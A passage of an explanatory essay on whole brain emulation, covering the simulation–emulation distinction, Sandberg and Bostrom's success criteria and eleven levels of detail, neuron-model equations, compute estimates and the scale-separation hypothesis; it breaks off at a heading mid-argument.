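# How Much Detail a Brain Emulation Needs: Levels of Emulation, Scale Separation and Consciousness

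## What a brain emulation is and what would count as success

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the roadmap that most later work refers back to. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It reports that researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the adult fruit fly, and have built models of the whole fly brain that reproduce some known circuit behaviour. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped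 volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful copy needs. Part of the difficulty is that "faithful" can mean several things. A model that predicts how a fly will feed may be able to leave out much of the chemistry, but a person who hopes to survive as software wants the copy to have experiences and to be the same person they are.

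### Some terms from neuroscience

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own signal out along a fibre called the axon. The junction where one neuron passes a signal to another is a synapse. The sending cell is usually called presynaptic and the receiving cell postsynaptic (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, *Neuronal Dynamics*).

The signal is electrical. The inside of a resting mammalian neuron sits about 70 millivolts below the outside (Kelly, *Brain Primer*), and arriving signals raise or lower this voltage. If their combined effect brings it to a threshold, the neuron produces a brief electrical impulse, called an action potential or spike, which travels down the axon towards the next cells. Ion channels make this possible. These proteins in the cell's membrane let particular charged atoms through, which makes the membrane selectively permeable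 (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, *Neuroscience*, 2001). Some channels open only when the voltage crosses the threshold, and their opening sets off the spike.

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. The glossary in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allows these connections to be between regions or between single neurons, so two connectomes can differ enormously in detail. The term now usually means a map of which neurons connect to which, with counts of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the source of nearly all such maps, captures very little about which receptors and ion channels are where. These help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

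### Some terms from philosophy

Philosophers use the word "conscious" in many senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) catalogues. The one that causes trouble for emulation is Thomas Nagel's, in which a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A mental state has what Ned Block calls "access consciousness" if the organism can use the state's information to guide what it does. An investigator could look for access consciousness in an emulation by tracing where information goes and what it affects, but there is no agreed procedure of that kind for Nagel's sense. Below, "consciousness" means Nagel's sense unless the text says otherwise.

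Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a simplified example, understood as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. On this view, anything with an internal state that plays this role, even an android, is in pain.

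Multiple realizability is the claim that different physical states can give rise to the same mental state. Hilary Putnam, who made it famous in the 1960s, argued that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain though their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Memory is another example. It depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees, and it might one day run on implanted silicon chips (Polger 2024, *Multiple Realizability*).

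Polger also reports growing doubt about how common the phenomenon is. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This looked like one capacity with two physical bases. Sceptics reply that the ferrets saw far worse than normal ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. In that case it is unclear whether either the capacity or its physical basis was the same as in normal ferrets.

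Multiple realizability supports functionalism but does not prove it. Someone can accept that humans and octopuses feel pain with different neurons and still deny that a program could feel it.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means having one program imitate the low-level workings of another program or of a machine. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics as well, "at some suitable level of description". A footnote in the roadmap gives a stricter version. Take a system S, such as a brain, with these rules:

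x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of S at time t, I is its input and O its output. The rule f takes S from one state to the next, and the rule g turns the state into an output. A model T has a state X and rules F and G of its own:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t))

O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if it gives the same outputs as S, within a tolerance, when it receives the same inputs and starts from a matching state, again within a tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F = f up to a bijective transformation of X, which means a relabelling that pairs each state of T with exactly one state of S. The extra condition rules out a model that gets the right answers only because someone has adjusted its output rule G. (In symbols Sandberg and Bostrom put the tolerance on the states, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε1, though their wording puts it on the outputs. The wording is the safer guide, since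 a model with a different sort of internal state offers nothing to subtract.)

Suppose S is a box that keeps a running total of the whole numbers a user types in, and lights a lamp whenever the total is odd. One copy stores the total in binary instead of decimal. Its states correspond one-to-one with those of the box and follow the same rule, so it is an emulation. A second copy stores only whether the total is odd or even. Its lamp always matches the original's, but many different totals correspond to each of its two states, so it is only a simulation. If we describe the original box as having just two states, odd and even, the second copy becomes an emulation under that description. Whether a model is an emulation therefore depends on the level at which we describe the original, and we need to justify our choice of level.

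Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of "relevant properties" a crucial issue. They illustrate it with software that emulates an old computer. The software reproduces the computer's processor, memory and inputs but ignores the underlying electronics, because they make no difference to the stored information. Reproducing an analogue video effect from the same machine may require emulating the electronics too.

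The definition is also too strict for brains. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Real brains also contain noise and still work. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then follow a path that the original might have followed, though perhaps not the one it did.

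### The language model and the diary

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. It is a simulation because its training does not give it the causes that produced the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there was none.

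This thought experiment slightly overstates the contrast. People invent childhood memories too, and a faithful emulation of such a person would do the same. But the emulation would invent them through the same process as the person, while the language model would use a different one.

A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Sandberg and Bostrom had already made a similar argument about recording a whole life. They estimated that the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed over 10^22 possible connections, and that a lifetime's recording of experience and action would take less than 2 × 10^14 bits. Listing which of the possible connections exist would take roughly 3 × 10^15 bits if the wiring had no regularities, more than ten times the size of the recording. Real wiring does have regularities, so the true figure is lower.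 The argument is about recovering the brain's internal state, and does not show that a recording would contain too little information to imitate the person's behavior well.

### The success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a hierarchy.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
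| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A combination of the two that maps the low-level objects of one brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
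| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job, and to find acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

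The first three criteria are milestones short of emulation. Criterion 3 is fairly modest, because a model could fall into something like sleep and wake again without being able to learn anything. At criterion 5, an observer who knew a particular animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

The criteria numbered 6 do not simply continue the climb. In its strongest form 6a is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether a reply comes from the person or the copy. That test looks only at outward conduct, so a sufficiently good simulation could pass it without meeting criterion 5, or even criterion 3. Criterion 6b concerns experience, and 6c asks whether the original person would have reason to care about the emulation's future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that these last achievements are hard to turn into tests, and that it is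 not obvious how far criteria 4 and 5 would entail them. (They also use "person emulation" in two ways, once for the emulation of a particular mind and once as another name for 6a.)

They do argue that if criterion 3 holds at a fine enough resolution, some or all of the others follow, "assuming some supervenience thesis". Supervenience here means that two things with all the same properties of one sort, such as physical properties, must also have the same properties of another sort, such as mental ones. They therefore expect that a particle-for-particle material copy of the brain would meet every criterion except possibly 6c, and that a simulation of every particle would plausibly suffice too.

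If experience supervenes on physical properties, a material copy of a brain has the same experiences as the original, because it shares all the brain's physical properties. This does not settle whether a computer simulating every particle of the brain would have those experiences too, since the computer is a different physical object, made of chips. To conclude that it would, one has to hold that experience depends on causal organisation, or on something else that the brain and the computer share. Adding detail to the simulation does not show that this is true.

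### The assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a plan that could turn out to be wrong. They took from Nick Szabo the principle that anyone who proposes an untested technology should identify its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them. Their assumptions are these:

- Physicalism: everything supervenes on the physical. They regard this as convenient but not necessary, since some non-physicalist theories would also let an emulation have a mind.
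- Multiple realizability, which only criterion 6b requires.
- Computability: a computer can in principle compute what the brain does, or, if some aspects of brain activity are uncomputable, these have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour.
- Non-organicism: modellers need to understand the brain's component parts and their interactions, and do not need a total understanding of the brain.
- Scale separation: at some resolution between the atom and the whole brain there is a cut-off below which finer detail makes no functional difference, so that a brain database at that resolution is enough for one or more of the higher criteria.
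- Component tractability: scientists can understand the smallest parts in the model well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could practically build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, not the entire body.

Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation up to and including criterion 6a does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. Criterion 6b also assumes a strong form of multiple realizability, in which a computer running a model of a brain can have the experience. Showing that bees and humans remember with different tissue is not enough to establish this.

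Two other assumptions also matter more for 6b than their wording suggests. Computability allows for uncomputable processes that don't affect behaviour, and brain-centredness requires only accurate behaviour. Neither covers processes that affect experience but not behaviour, if such processes exist. Scale separation assumes a cut-off that is enough for "one or more" of the higher criteria, so a cut-off that is enough for criterion 5 might not be enough for 6b.

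If non-organicism is true, engineers can build an emulation from a list of parts and local rules without learning how the parts produce a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers might know every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these give rise to consciousness or intelligence. A working emulation would therefore not necessarily come with a theory for determining whether it is conscious.

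### What the engineering documents leave aside

Sandberg and Bostrom say they will mainly examine criteria 1 to 5, and will not examine 6a to 6c because of the conceptual difficulties of consciousness. Their workshop had already set aside theory of mind, personal identity and ethics, expecting later workshops to take them up. Zanichelli and colleagues also say in their preface that they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality. They propose minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, covering features such as connectivity, cell types and plasticity, and separately measure faithfulness by how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. Both groups' standards concern structure, activity and behaviour.

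This is a reasonable division of labour for engineers, who can measure spikes and movements, but it means that neither of the main engineering documents contains a test of whether a working copy is conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. But a faithful copy of a person who talks about their experiences will talk about experiences too, so its makers would need some further reason to take that talk as a sign of consciousness.

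The roadmap lists eleven levels of emulation, from high-level information processing to quantum interactions. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether any of these levels is enough for a copy to behave as the original would. The second is whether that same level is also enough for consciousness.

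## The candidate levels, from brain regions to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven levels from a hierarchy that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. Each level is defined by the finest kind of part that a model represents. Level 1 is the coarsest and level 11 the finest.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and the steps that process it, as in classic AI |
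| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each region as a functional module, connected to the others in a pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds individual spikes, each neuron's firing properties, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states |
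| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (the small molecules of cell chemistry) |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way several protein chains fit together into one working unit |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the places where these units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
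| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule, or a mechanical model of every molecule in the brain |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels 1 and 2 contain no neurons. Level 2 also uses wiring that everyone in the species shares, so its connections would not distinguish one person's brain from another's. Levels 4 to 10 each keep what the previous level had and add to it.

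A finer model needs more data but less understanding of what the brain computes. A molecular model needs an enormous amount of simple information, such as the type and position of every molecule, and follows mechanical laws that physicists understand well. A model of brain regions needs much less information, but researchers must first work out what each region computes.

The choice of level also affects how finely the brain must be scanned. The thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres across or less, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a microscope would have to resolve about 5 nanometres to trace them.

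The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Level 4 includes some models whose basic unit is a minicolumn, a small vertical group of cortical neurons, instead of a single cell. A neuron model with realistic ion channels but no branches has the chemistry of level 5 and the shape of level 4.

### One neuron and one synapse at five levels

At level 3, a neuron or a group of neurons is a unit with a firing rate:

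τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ(Σ_j w_ij r_j + I_i)

Here r_i is the rate of unit i, I_i is its input from outside the network, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j. The function φ turns the total input into a rate, and τ sets how quickly the unit responds. In this model, a synapse is little more than the number w_ij. Sandberg and Bostrom allow five bytes per synapse, with three to record which units it connects, one for its strength and one for an extra state variable.

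A firing rate does not record whether two neurons fired together, or which fired first. This could matter, because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the order of spikes a few milliseconds apart. Some visual recognition also happens too quickly for neurons to average their firing over time. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the evidence that spike timing is essential was incomplete, but they considered it safer to assume that an emulation must capture it.

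The simplest neuron at level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It has one variable, the voltage u:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

If u reaches a threshold, the neuron produces a spike and u returns to a reset value.

Suppose the neuron rests at −70 millivolts, with a threshold of −55 and a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. An input that would raise the voltage by 10 millivolts takes it towards −60, so the neuron never fires. Twice that input takes it towards −50, so it crosses the threshold after about 14 milliseconds. If it resets to −70 each time, it fires about 70 times a second.

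A level 4 synapse has a strength, a time course for its effect, and often a memory of recent use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, x is the fraction of the synapse's resources that is currently available:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_rec between spikes

x → x − U x at each spike

The effect of a spike is proportional to w U x, with x taken just before the spike. If U is one half and three spikes arrive almost at once, the second has half the effect of the first and the third has a quarter. The synapse then recovers over a time set by τ_rec. Modellers can add a learning rule that changes w according to the order of spikes, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the simple versions fail to reproduce effects that depend on firing frequency or on bursts.

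Level 5 models usually divide the neuron into compartments and give each one its own voltage and ion channels. The equations come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + Σ_k G_k (V_k − V) + I

dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m, with equations of the same form for h and n

V is the voltage of the compartment and C is its capacity to hold charge. The first three terms on the right are the sodium current, the potassium current and a constant leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The gating variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. The sum over k couples the compartment to its neighbours, and I is any other input current.

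These equations contain no threshold rule. A rise in V opens sodium gates, which lets in positive charge and raises V further. Then h falls, potassium gates open, and V drops back.

At this level, a synapse is modeled as a conductance with current g(t)(V − E_syn), so its effect depends on the voltage where it sits on the neuron. Magnesium ions largely block NMDA receptors near the resting voltage. Two synapses with these receptors, close together on a dendrite, can therefore have more effect than the sum of their separate effects, because each helps to unblock the other. A point neuron can't represent this dependence on location because it has no dendrites.

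The number of compartments greatly affects how much computation an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 per neuron, roughly one per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work suggesting that two to five are often enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body interact. Both versions belong to level 5.

More biological detail does not always produce a wider range of firing patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom include a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which counts the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, that each model needs to simulate a millisecond of activity. The integrate-and-fire model needs 5 and reproduces 3 of the listed features of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1,200 and reproduces 19. Izhikevich's own two-variable model needs 13 and reproduces 21, although it does not represent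 ion channels. Its speed advantage may be smaller than this suggests, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that solving it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

At level 6 the model also tracks concentrations. The usual rule is the law of mass action, under which a reaction's rate is proportional to the concentrations of the substances that react. If a neurotransmitter T binds to a free receptor R to form the pair TR, then

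d[TR]/dt = k_on [T][R] − k_off [TR]

where square brackets mean concentration. A level 5 modeller chooses the curve g(t) in advance. In a level 6 model it follows from how much transmitter the synapse releases, how fast the transmitter disappears and how many receptors it binds. Level 7 uses the same sort of equation for proteins, including those that strengthen a synapse during learning. Biologists have identified about 200 chemical species involved in synaptic plasticity, though Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs.

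Mass action assumes that molecules mix freely and that there are many of them, but neither is always true inside a synapse. A femtolitre of solution at a concentration of 100 nanomolar contains only about 60 molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models in which a chemical switch is stable in larger volumes but becomes unstable below roughly a femtolitre.

A level 10 model follows the molecules one by one. An ion channel is open or closed, and in a short time Δt a closed gate opens with probability α(V)Δt. The smooth variable m in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations is the average over a great many such gates. A full mechanical model goes further and calculates how the particles move:

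M_i d²r_i/dt² = −∂E/∂r_i

Here M_i and r_i are the mass and position of particle i, and E is the energy of the whole arrangement. There is no separate equation for a synapse, which is just a region containing certain molecules.

Molecular simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds of simulated time, and a few microseconds at most. Ion channels often operate over milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that molecular simulation will mainly supply coarser models with numbers such as the rates at which channels open.

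### The workshop's opinion

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 4 to 6 because of an informal workshop poll about the resolution whole brain emulation would require, in which "the consensus appeared to be level 4‐6". Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that early emulations might need parts from levels 8 and 9, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5.

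This is weak evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants, including philosophers and an economist, but does not record how many answered the poll. People at a workshop on brain emulation were also probably more hopeful about it than neuroscientists in general.

Fiala thought level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture what is specific to an individual brain. He expected that level 6 or finer would probably be needed to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell, changes in proteins and random synaptic transmission contribute to the brain's computation. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. If they were right, a level 4 model might behave like a human brain without behaving like any particular person's.

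The participants also agreed on a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Such a scan shows the shapes of cells and synapses, but not all the values needed for the model's equations. "Silent" synapses, for example, lack a common type of receptor and pass on no signal until something activates them, yet they look the same as working synapses in electron micrographs. But for ordinary synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study of mouse cortex in which size reliably predicted strength. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans.

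Experts still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report views ranging from neuron-by-neuron reconstruction to modelling the shapes of individual molecules, but do not count how many people hold each.

### Storage and processing

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate what it would take to store a human brain emulation and run it in real time. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

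| Level | Items to track | Storage (terabytes) | Time steps per second | Processing (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | 0.00003 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | 10^13 connections | 50 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | 10^15 connections | 8,000 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
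| 6 | 10^16 compartments, 100 metabolites each | 10^6 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 proteins and metabolites each | 10^7 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | As level 7, with 10 states for each protein | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | As level 7, with 100 states or locations for each | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | 10^25 molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11 | About 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules that carry quantum states | No estimate | 10^13 to 10^20 | No estimate |

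At level 4, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections of eight bytes each, four to record what the connection links and four for its state. That makes 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. Each connection also takes 10 operations at each of 1,000 steps a second, for a total of 10^19 operations a second. The roadmap gives 10^18, which is ten times too low on its own assumptions.

The level 5 row is inconsistent in a different way. It assumes 1,000 operations "per ms per compartment", which for 10^15 compartments makes 10^21 operations a second. The printed figure is 10^22 because it counts the 1,000 operations at each of 10,000 steps a second, or ten times per millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap estimates only 1.2 × 10^18 for almost the same model, with 10^11 neurons of 10^4 compartments each, because it treats Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per millisecond as operations per second. With the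 units corrected, the appendix also gives about 10^21.

The same appendix gives this model's memory requirement as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, but its stated inputs, 14 bytes for each of 10^15 compartments, come to 1.12 × 10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger figure as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

These slips do not change the overall trend, a rise of 28 orders of magnitude in computing demand between level 3 and level 10. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and say that an extra factor of ten delays their forecasts by only about five years. But the slips do matter to anyone using the table to choose between levels 4 and 5, because the printed figures differ by a factor of 10,000 and the corrected ones by a factor of only 100.

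The method of computing can matter as much as the level. The level 4 estimate assumes a program that updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, but an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, as in one of the roadmap's worked examples, the estimate drops from 10^19 to about 10^16 FLOP/s. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the computer must also keep track of the spikes, and smaller still in densely connected networks that fire a lot. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are harder to simulate this way because their variables change continuously.

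### What computers can do now

The roadmap also forecast when each level would become affordable for one million dollars. For level 4 it gave 2019 if supercomputer prices kept falling at their recent rate, and 2042 based on the trend for ordinary computers. The earlier date was far too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues put the speed of El Capitan, a 2020s supercomputer, at more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the cost of a typical machine of this kind at about 600 million dollars. Clusters built for AI training can do more operations per second, though at lower numerical precision.

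Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. They also estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. For 70 million neurons, that comes to 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s and roughly 1 to 2 terabytes, consistent with both totals.

The website summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse, at least fifty times the smaller estimate. It does not explain the difference, which probably comes from how synapses are updated. At the website's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain has about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. Updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds would take 2.2 petaFLOP/s at one operation per update, or 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s at a few operations per update. The smaller estimate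 is too low to allow this, so it must be based on event-driven synapses.

On the smaller estimate, a single modern graphics processor (GPU) is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain but has too little memory. The largest GPU memory that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over at least four to seven GPUs, which would have to exchange spikes continually. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains are memory and the connections between chips.

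In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious obstacle than memory. But peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

For a human brain, the website gives 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 FLOP/s. The processing figure is the same as the corrected level 4 estimate from 2008.

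### The level of each large simulation

| Simulation | Size | Speed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 synapses | 50 days for one second of activity | 4 |
| Cortex model on Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million neurons with 6 compartments each, 11 billion synapses | About 6,000 times slower than real time | 5 |
| Spiking network on Blue Gene, 2007 | 8 million neurons, 6,300 synapses each | 10 times slower | 4 |
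| Human-scale model, 2024 | Close to the scale of a human brain, on about 14,000 GPUs | 120 times slower | 4 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | A mouse cortex, with many compartments per neuron | Not compared here | 5 |

Izhikevich could simulate a network on the scale of a human brain with only 27 processors because he did not store the connections. His program regenerated them whenever it needed them. This works if the connections follow a random rule, but an actual person's wiring would have to be stored.

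The figure for the 2024 run's speed comes from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). Schons, who led the 2025 report, attributes the slow pace to the connections between the GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale runs as feasibility tests that rest on simplified biophysics.

The model on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, is more detailed, since it calculates ion flows and voltages in many parts of each neuron. The Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, says the model draws on its databases of cell types and connections in the mouse brain. These do not include a map of every synapse in one mouse, because no such map exists yet. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and is also an author of the 2025 report, calls it a "technical milestone" that shows much larger models are achievable.

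These runs show that a computer can execute a model of a given size at a given level, but not that the level is sufficient or that the model has the wiring of any particular animal.

### From one ladder to several scales

A single scale of levels ties together choices that can be made separately. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, "modulation states" first appear at level 5, along with ion channels and voltages, although a modeller could add a chemical such as dopamine to a network of point neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom did allow that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts of the system. Zanichelli and colleagues make the separation explicit by scoring a model on each of seven dimensions.

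| Dimension | Least detailed | In between | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules from biological studies or partial maps | A complete, verified connectome |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | One or more brain areas, up to about the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One type | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons, or finer subclasses | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
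| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes, or learning rules based on spike timing | Full plasticity, with connections growing and disappearing |
| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Point neurons | Neurons with compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | One or several chemical systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | From hundreds of milliseconds down to the timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

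Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the roadmap correspond roughly to the "neuron model" row. The roadmap's finest levels have no clear counterpart, because none of the seven dimensions requires tracking individual proteins or molecules.

Zanichelli and colleagues use these dimensions to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must have before they will call it an emulation at all. As the website summarises it, the model must:

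- include approximately all of the brain's neurons
- be constrained by an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent different types of cell
- use at least point neurons
- operate on the timescale of spikes.

The website sets the threshold for a "whole brain" at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full report sets it at 90% of the neurons. Plasticity and neuromodulation are in the table of dimensions but not in the website's list of minimum requirements, so a model could meet those requirements without being able to learn.

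On the old ladder, this is a level 4 model with the wiring of a real brain. The Fugaku model does not qualify because it covers only the cortex and lacks a complete synaptic connectome, although its neurons are more detailed than the definition requires. A much simpler model of a whole fly brain with a complete connectome could qualify.

In his guide, Schons uses a stricter standard, which he calls "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires neurons with many compartments, connections that can grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, cells other than neurons, and a virtual body. He says he needed his own working definition because there is no official one. The two standards come from the same project and year, and neither is based on an experiment showing that its list of requirements is the right one.

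A lack of data may limit modellers on each dimension before hardware does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the need for more and better experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which rates a model by how detailed, complete and easy to update its underlying measurements are. The researchers behind the scale consider a full map of human synapses far out of reach for now. They propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and a whole-brain MRI scan of one person. This model would follow actual synapses in a few places and rely on averages almost everywhere else, so no single level on the 2008 ladder would describe it.

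## Stating the scale-separation hypothesis so that it can fail

Anyone who builds an emulation at one of these levels assumes that a summary of the finer detail can replace it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation and state it in two ways. When they introduce it, they suppose that there is at least one cut-off between the atom and the whole brain at which a parts list and a complete scan would allow "the higher criteria to be met". The version in their list of assumptions is much easier to satisfy because it requires only "one or more" of those criteria. A cut-off at which a copy could fall asleep and wake up, but never learn anything, would satisfy it.

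They also say that at a cut-off, the larger or slower dynamics are "not functionally sensitive" to the smaller or faster ones. In the brain, they suggest, a simple rule for a synapse's strength might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that the activity of minicolumns could replace that of individual neurons. They consider the scale of atoms a likely cut-off, but one that would require a lot of computation.

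### Lasers, computers and turbulence

Sandberg and Bostrom take the idea from the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand, who has studied when a model of a system's small parts can yield numerical predictions about the whole. This depends on whether the relevant quantities, such as times, lengths or forces, differ by orders of magnitude. For example, every planet pulls on the Earth, but the Sun pulls so much harder that a calculation of the Earth's orbit works well with only the Sun and the Earth.

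Scale separation is less obvious in a laser, which contains something like 10^23 atoms, all interacting with the light inside it. No computer could solve the equations for every atom. But when the laser switches on, the light field changes far more slowly than the atoms do. The atoms adjust to it almost at once, so a physicist can write their state in terms of the field and solve an equation for the field alone. In a computer, the separation is between electric currents and logic. A circuit treats a range of voltages as a 1, so small variations in voltage do not change the result of a calculation.

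Turbulence is the roadmap's example of a system without scale separation. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction damps out the smallest. Eddies of every size and speed are active at once, so there is no gap between scales below which a simulation could leave out the detail. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that large-scale predictions are impossible without simulating the entire microscale.

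That is too strong. Engineers often calculate the large eddies directly and estimate the effect of the smallest ones with a formula, which works if the two are far enough apart in size. The standard equations of fluid flow also leave out individual molecules. Quanta Magazine explains that pressure and viscosity are enough to describe and control a flow, and that the paths of individual molecules add nothing useful. There is therefore a clean cut-off between the eddies and the molecules, though not among the eddies themselves.

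### Three claims under one name

When people say that the brain's scales separate, they may mean any of these:

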